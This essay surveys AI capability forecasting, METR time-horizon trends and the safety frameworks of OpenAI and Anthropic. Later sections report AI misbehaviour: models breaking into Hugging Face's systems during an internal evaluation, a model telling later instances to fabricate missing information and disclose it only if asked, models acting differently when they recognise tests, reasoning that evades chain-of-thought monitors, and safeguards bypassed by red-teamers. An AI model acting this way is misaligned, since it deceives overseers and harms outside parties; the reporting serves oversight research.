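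Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that James Maynard of the University of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Mathematicians may need that time, because Alpöge says even he doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

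The proof also bears on OpenAI's October collection, which includes a model-generated argument that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain region away from Riemann's line. If all the relevant zeros lie on the line, that conclusion is true, but the argument for it may still be unsound.

The case is less useful for judging what a model can do alone, because Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards promising approaches. He wrote, though, that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement did not name the version of Claude, so nobody can connect the result with a particular upgrade.

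The timing of the proof, however, was a well-documented surprise. In August, Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed and produced a related but much weaker result, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. The company said at the time that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The proof came about three months later. Anthropic's statement concerned only one set of methods, not whether AI would ever succeed, but the company gave no sign that it expected a proof so soon.

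### How steady progress can suddenly become useful

One argument that these abilities developed continuously is that developers train models heavily on programming and mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers, as in DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero. Exploiting a flaw is similar to programming, and proving a new theorem is similar to solving a contest problem, so years of such training very likely helped. Earlier gains were also steady in both fields. AISI had seen models progress from beginners' problems to expert ones, and mathematicians had reported occasional successes before OpenAI's results arrived in large numbers.

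But steady progress can produce sudden results. Suppose that a model has an ability score, that each problem has a difficulty score, and that the two determine how often the model succeeds:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−2 × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose also that a contest problem has a difficulty of 6 and an open problem a difficulty of 10, and that every upgrade raises the model's ability by one point. The last column shows the average success rate for a set of problems spread evenly over difficulties from 6 to 14.

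| Ability | Contest problem | Open problem | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0.03% | 7% |
| 7 | 88% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 8 | 98% | 1.8% | 28% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 12% | 39% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 88% | 61% |
| 12 | almost 100% | 98% | 72% |

A team that posed ten open problems to each version would probably see no solutions at an ability of 8, one at 9 and five at 10. The team could not predict this jump from the contest problems, because the model would already be solving nearly all of them. The upgrade from 9 to 10 would feel like a breakthrough, although the model improved by the same amount as from 8 to 9. For a mathematician, as for an attacker, only finished solutions count, and their number does change suddenly.

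With the mixed set, the same upgrades add about ten percentage points each time. The change therefore looks more gradual when the problems vary more in difficulty. Open problems probably vary a great deal, since some are open because generations of experts failed to solve them and others because few people tried. That points to a more gradual rise than Pachocki's account suggests, unless the upgrade he describes was unusually large.

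OpenAI could test this by giving the next few models the same 4,000 or so problems that produced its 372 families of results, with the same amount of computing. Those results imply a success rate of very roughly 9 percent, although some families contain several results and OpenAI decided which ones to publish. An upgrade of one point on this scale would raise the rate to about 43 percent if the problems were all about equally hard, or to about 20 percent if their difficulty varied as widely as in the mixed set. The new models' success rates would show which curve is closer to the truth.

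## What forecasters predicted and what happened

Anthropic's August statement about the Riemann hypothesis gave no probability and no date, so nobody could score it as a forecast. In forecasting contests, participants say how likely each outcome is by a fixed date, and the organisers compare these probabilities with what happened. Several contests since 2021 have included questions about AI, so we can check how wrong people were and in which direction.

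### Contest mathematics

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score of any AI system on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

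Each participant gave a probability distribution instead of a single number. Hypermind typically pays forecasters by a proper scoring rule, so they do best on average by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, which is one such rule, someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70 percent, 0.25 for saying 50 percent, and 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

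| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals, the ranges they thought had a nine in ten chance of containing the result. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9 percent, and the forecasters expected 52 percent in June 2025, but models reached about that level three years early. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that even this forecast greatly surprised him. But models did slightly worse than predicted on altered images.

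The forecast for MATH missed by so much partly because of timing. Minerva, the model that raised the record from about 7 to 50 percent, came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked slightly too high, but the forecasts for later years would still have been far too low.

Neither low pay nor Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter, is enough to explain the forecasters' errors. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

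Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked the forecasts he had published in July 2022. The actual MATH score, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly more accurate than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two models that already existed would give 74.2 percent. When he reviewed the reasons he had written down for his own forecasts, he found he had forgotten that larger models would be trained on more data.

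### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group assigned to what later happened in AI.

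| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, because about one in twelve events given a probability of 8.6 percent should happen. Four forecasts that miss in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't four independent mistakes, because faster progress in language models would have raised all four results.

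The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected more progress, but expecting more progress made them less accurate on climate technology. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate.

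### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
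| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They were also almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But the group was unusual, in that half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A typical researcher might not have predicted the benchmark results as accurately.

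Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, the figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

Forecasters may have overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark contains errors. Epoch AI doubted this explanation in its analysis because it estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it had audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the full set of 500, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only 84 percent.

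The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

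A reader of the institute's account pointed out that the test behind this apparent five-year miss is small. It had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The problems also change every few months, and the question asks for the best score on any set, so one easy set can settle it early.

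### Extending the trend

The main alternative to asking people for forecasts is to assume that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that made this assumption. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the formula, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

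Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that it is hard to find an AI trend long enough to extend, because researchers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones whose scores are not comparable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a common scale based on how much time people need to complete a task.

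They first timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in programming, from a few seconds' work to a full day's. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for how each model's success depends on length:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ human time for the task)^β

The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 1 and the horizon is eight hours. On four-hour tasks, the odds of success are 2 to 1, or 67 percent. On two-hour tasks they are 4 to 1, or 80 percent, so this model's 80 percent horizon is only two hours. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that many real tasks need the higher reliability. Neither horizon is the time the AI itself takes to finish a task.

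Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 50 percent horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ziegler and colleagues had found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and suspected that the pace had increased in 2024.

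### How a faster pace enlarges errors

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, reports that the time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 17 times | 295 times |
| 131 days | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 48 times |
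| 196 days | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |

If the best model's horizon is one hour today, in two years it would be 13 hours at the slowest rate and 295 hours, more than seven working weeks, at the fastest. Year-old information is also further out of date at the fastest rate, because the horizon grows 17-fold in a year instead of 3.6-fold.

Faster progress makes it harder to predict what level a model will have reached by a given day, but easier to predict when it will reach a given level, at least if the pace is steady. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model needs a horizon of 100 hours to do a certain job, but it really needs 1,000. The forecast will be too early by about ten months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and by about 21 months if it doubles every 196 days.

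It is unclear which rate to use. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Estimates from later in the year put the doubling time at about four months.

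Experts seem to have used the older, slower rate of one doubling every seven months. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest 80 percent horizon for the end of 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. At the older rate, 1.5 hours in late April would grow to 3.4 by the end of December, matching the experts' median. With a doubling every four months, it would grow to 6.4.

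METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The same experts gave 2030 as the median year for reaching eight hours. Getting from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours would take less than a year at the slower of these two rates, so the experts must have expected progress to slow considerably.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks the model usually completes and some it usually fails. If the model can do nearly all the tasks, the results put a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less.

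The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. As a result, its 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the fastest of the three rates and two years at the slowest. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

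The scale is also uneven at shorter task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of GPT-4 and o1 are near the two ends of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the rapid growth between them may come from the scale. This can't explain the growth since o1, because almost all of it is above 30 minutes.

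Other critics, including Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, object that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR had acknowledged itself. A computer can score every task, none involves working with other people or AI systems, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These objections count more against the length of the horizons than against their growth rate. If every real task were five times as hard as a test task of the same length, all the horizons would be five times too long, but they would double just as often. The growth rate would be wrong, however, if models were improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

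METR's latest results suggest that this may be happening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is an update based on publicly available models. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at programming. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. We can't tell from these results how fast models' judgment is improving, because earlier models were not given the same tasks.

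### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up dramatically. Its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning a system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

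The forecasters soon moved their dates later. In May 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the team, changed their forecasting model in response to feedback, which made him somewhat less confident of seeing a superhuman coder by 2027. By the end of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for a similar milestone was late 2029. He defined it as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

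Then the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's new median as mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's timelines became slightly shorter again. The median moved to 2028 partly because the team had started using METR's revised tasks. A forecast can therefore move by months just because researchers measure old models differently.

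By November 2026, people disagreed about whether the world was behind the scenario or ahead of it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is well behind. In data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that agents complete much shorter tasks in real work than either the scenario or METR's trend implies. The length of tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with 80 percent reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October than either had projected. He had little data from Anthropic, which publishes less about this.

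In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi thinks that events are several months ahead of the scenario. He cites a METR study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. Both could be right, since agents that need frequent help from people can still make those people much faster. But the scenario assumes that faster research and agents that can work alone for long periods arrive together, and on this evidence they have not.

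### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's study of Anthropic measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which handles changing benchmarks in another way. Epoch AI relates ability and difficulty to scores by the same formula as in the example of contest and open problems, except that each benchmark also has its own slope, and finds the values that best fit all the published scores. It can then compare two models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the two tests. The method doesn't need human completion times, but its units mean little by themselves, so a gain of ten points doesn't correspond to any particular new ability.

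GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167. Using data through 2025, Epoch AI had calculated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Thirteen months at that rate would raise GPT-5's score to about 166, so the trend held almost exactly for released models.

The results are different if unreleased models are included. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and saw results from several unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training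 compute did not cause it.

According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If AI caused just over half of the increase, it alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5. At the bottom of the confidence interval, though, the factor would be about 1.25, which is within Greenblatt's range. Outsiders can't determine the true figure, because METR's published report is heavily redacted and they don't have access to the unreleased models.

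### What people can and cannot forecast

Forecasters have done best with quantities that combine many abilities and change steadily, such as the Epoch index for released models and the pretraining loss that OpenAI predicted for GPT-4. METR's time horizon is less reliable. It has grown regularly enough to extrapolate for a year or so, but estimates of its growth rate still differ by a factor of two.

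Forecasts for individual benchmarks have a mixed record. The 2025 survey was almost exactly right about some tests but off by 20 points on Cybench. In 2022, a single model's result proved the MATH forecast wrong. Wide intervals help, and Steinhardt's second round suggests that practice does too.

Forecasts of when AI would reach specific achievements have been less accurate. Experts expected AI to win at Go about eight years later than it did, and superforecasters gave it almost no chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal as early as it did. But the people who first proposed dates for a superhuman coder now think those dates were too early. Trends in general ability don't show how hard a specific task will be or whether a company will decide to work on it, and the date depends on both. Practical effects are even harder to forecast, as shown by the forecasts of revenue and public concern,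 which were wrong in opposite directions.

None of these contests could have covered box surfing or emergent misalignment, because someone has to think of an ability before they can write a question about it. The AI Digest survey came closer with questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of broad risks. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would reach "high" in 2025, and it did. Such a question can cover a dangerous ability that no forecaster has imagined, provided that the developer's tests detect it and the developer keeps the risk category. The survey's question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

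## How developers test for abilities they did not expect

The ratings in AI Digest's question come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic first published a similar document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under such policies, developers usually list some dangerous abilities, set a capability threshold for each, test new models, and add safeguards when a model gets near a threshold. This works only if the ability is on the list, the test detects it, and the test comes early enough.

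### OpenAI's thresholds

The 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, each area has two levels. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI also keeps a list of abilities that it doesn't yet understand well or can't test properly. These include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly on a test.

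OpenAI expected its models to reach the High level in cybersecurity before one did. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI therefore began to plan as though every new model could be rated High. It gave the first High rating on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026).

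The first Critical rating came about seven months after the first High rating, although one critic had written in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI said on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the rating at the start of September. A developer that tested its models every six months would have run only one or two tests between the two ratings.

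### What Anthropic changed

Early versions of Anthropic's policy required new tests after a set increase in training compute, and at least every three months. As a safety margin, the tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a threshold even if Anthropic scaled up its training sixfold.

Both rules caused problems in the first year. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and Anthropic admitted that its methods could not confidently predict one. It relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic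 had described the same forecasting problem in 2022.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made a larger change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of ability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't provide them. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, justifies the change by arguing that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model for safety reasons only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and only while it believes its lead is significant, though it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

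*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the policy's rewrite, says that people had too easily taken the old policy for a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Even if that is true, a company that can continue whenever its lead disappears gives outsiders less assurance about what will happen after a bad test result.

Anthropic also relies less on fixed tests. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. One way for a model to reach its threshold for AI research is to help double the pace of AI progress, which is hard to measure. If progress had been equivalent to a ninefold increase in training compute each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase each year. METR estimates that the recent speed-up at Anthropic is just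 below a doubling, but the confidence interval includes values above and below a doubling. METR therefore could not settle whether the pace had doubled, even after a long investigation with access to unreleased models.

### Safety margins and the pace of progress

Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once its time horizon reaches 40 hours, and tests its best model every six months. Between tests, the horizon grows about 4.1 times at the fastest of METR's rates and 1.9 times at the slowest. To avoid passing 40 hours before the next test, the company has to act once a test shows a horizon of about 10 hours at the fastest rate, or about 21 hours at the slowest.

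| Time between tests | When to act if the horizon doubles every 89 days | When to act if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 32 hours | 36 hours |
| Three months | 20 hours | 29 hours |
| Six months | 9.7 hours | 21 hours |
| One year | 2.3 hours | 11 hours |

Anthropic went from three to six months between tests, which at the fastest rate would double the margin it needs. But more frequent tests leave less time for elicitation, and a hurried test may miss the ability.

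A wide margin also has drawbacks. If the company in this example prepares for the fastest rate but the horizon actually doubles every 196 days, it will add its safeguards 7 to 13 months before it needs them. During those months, filters may block legitimate work, such as a security team's search for flaws in its own software. Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers.

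Measurement error makes the choice harder. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. Acting on the best estimate might leave a dangerous model without safeguards, but a company that acted on the upper limit would already treat Opus 4.6 as past the 40-hour threshold.

The calculation also assumes steady growth, but the number of working Firefox attacks rose from 2 with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview. A 4.1-fold margin would have allowed for about eight. No reasonable margin of this kind is wide enough for abilities that rise from almost nothing.

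### How an ability escapes the tests

Developers can miss an ability simply because nobody tests for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, although a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a section on harmful manipulation. In September 2026, the company began to publish reports of misbehaviour before it had explained or fixed the cause. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six. In one, a model in training gave later instances of itself instructions to make up missing information and disclose this only if the user asked. Early reports help other developers test for the same behaviour, though each report comes after at least one model has shown it.

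Developers can miss an ability they are testing for if their tests don't draw out the model's best performance. Anthropic found that some of its earlier tests had not used chain of thought, or had not scored the model on the best of several attempts. A single attempt can badly understate what a model can do, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems. However, Anthropic thought these gaps were unlikely to have made it seriously underestimate its models.

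A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧*, reports that OpenAI found in November that models behaved differently in safety tests than in similar real tasks. More attempts and better prompts won't necessarily correct this, since the model may recognise those attempts as tests too. A safety margin doesn't help much either, because nobody knows how far the score is from the model's behaviour in real use.

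Finally, a company may use a model internally before anyone has evaluated it thoroughly. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A model can therefore harm outsiders before its developer releases it, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent that harm.

Anthropic's policy covers some of this period by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. The 30 days begin with that determination, not with the model's first use. At the fastest of METR's rates, time horizons would grow by about a quarter in 30 days, so the larger uncertainty is how long Anthropic takes to recognise the risk.

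### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Developers design each test to measure a particular ability, but someone who reads a model's chain of thought might notice a plan that nobody had thought to test for. The real goal of Anthropic's reward-hacking model, for example, appeared in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls a model more monitorable if its reasoning and actions make unsafe behaviour easier to detect.

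The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes Pachocki, the chief scientist, as writing in September that the reliability of reading a model's chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". One of his reasons is that a model's reasoning now blends with the conversation, which the company has to supervise. Training that makes the conversation acceptable could therefore also change how the reasoning reads. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that advanced models may also do more of their computation without writing it down.

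These statements are fairly strong evidence, because OpenAI has relied heavily on the method and has little to gain from saying that it is getting worse. They don't show how quickly this is happening. A model's actions can leave evidence even if its written reasoning is misleading, so OpenAI's new system also examines the model's actions and internal activity. Small detectors check the internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

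If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Unlike a capability test, this system can detect an attack by a method nobody had foreseen, as long as the attack involves something it looks for, such as data theft or unauthorised access. But it works only once the model has begun to act, and a fast model may be able to do a lot in 30 minutes.

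### Pauses and safety cases

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some research workloads and moved them to more secure systems. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

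A month later, on 20 September, a configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this pause had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining of its new models by six weeks but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

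OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but not from what the model might do inside OpenAI, so the company now reviews safety before each new stage of development. It also now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their isolation as a test.

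The new process includes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour before large training runs can continue.

Under a threshold rule, a developer that finds no dangerous ability can usually proceed, even if the evidence is unclear. With a safety case, it has to explain why its tests would have found the ability if the model had it, or why the model couldn't do much harm with it. The argument about limited harm is more useful against surprises. If a model has no route to the internet, it can't attack an outside company, whatever skills it has picked up. But this argument fails if the isolation has a flaw, as it did on 20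 September. The developer's own staff still decide whether the safety case is good enough.

### Outside evaluators and forecasts

Governments and independent groups test some models, but with limited access and authority. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a way around all of the model's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer points out that the institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI was also not obliged to follow the institute's advice.

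Anthropic's policy requires an external review of its risk reports only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements. But they cannot stop a model, and Anthropic can receive their comments after it has made its decision.

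The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI instead asks companies that sign it to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability for each date. Such forecasts would help even if many were wrong, because a regulator could compare them with what happened. In February, for example, OpenAI could have estimated the probability of a Critical cyber rating by the end of the year.

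Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly no longer believe that the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources on internal debates at both companies. Some people want to keep future models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Later articles, including 郑's, repeat the Axios report, so they don't independently confirm it. The sources are anonymous, and some are outside the two companies, so the report is good evidence of a serious dispute but doesn't show how many employees take each side.

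OpenAI told Axios that its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face incident supports this. Keeping the best models internal would also give outside researchers fewer chances to find abilities the developer missed.

### Relying on resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think slow adoption and general resilience matter more than foreseeing what a model can do. In their view, organisations adopt AI gradually because it has to learn from mistakes in real work, some of them expensive. This gives people time to adapt even if abilities improve quickly in the laboratory.

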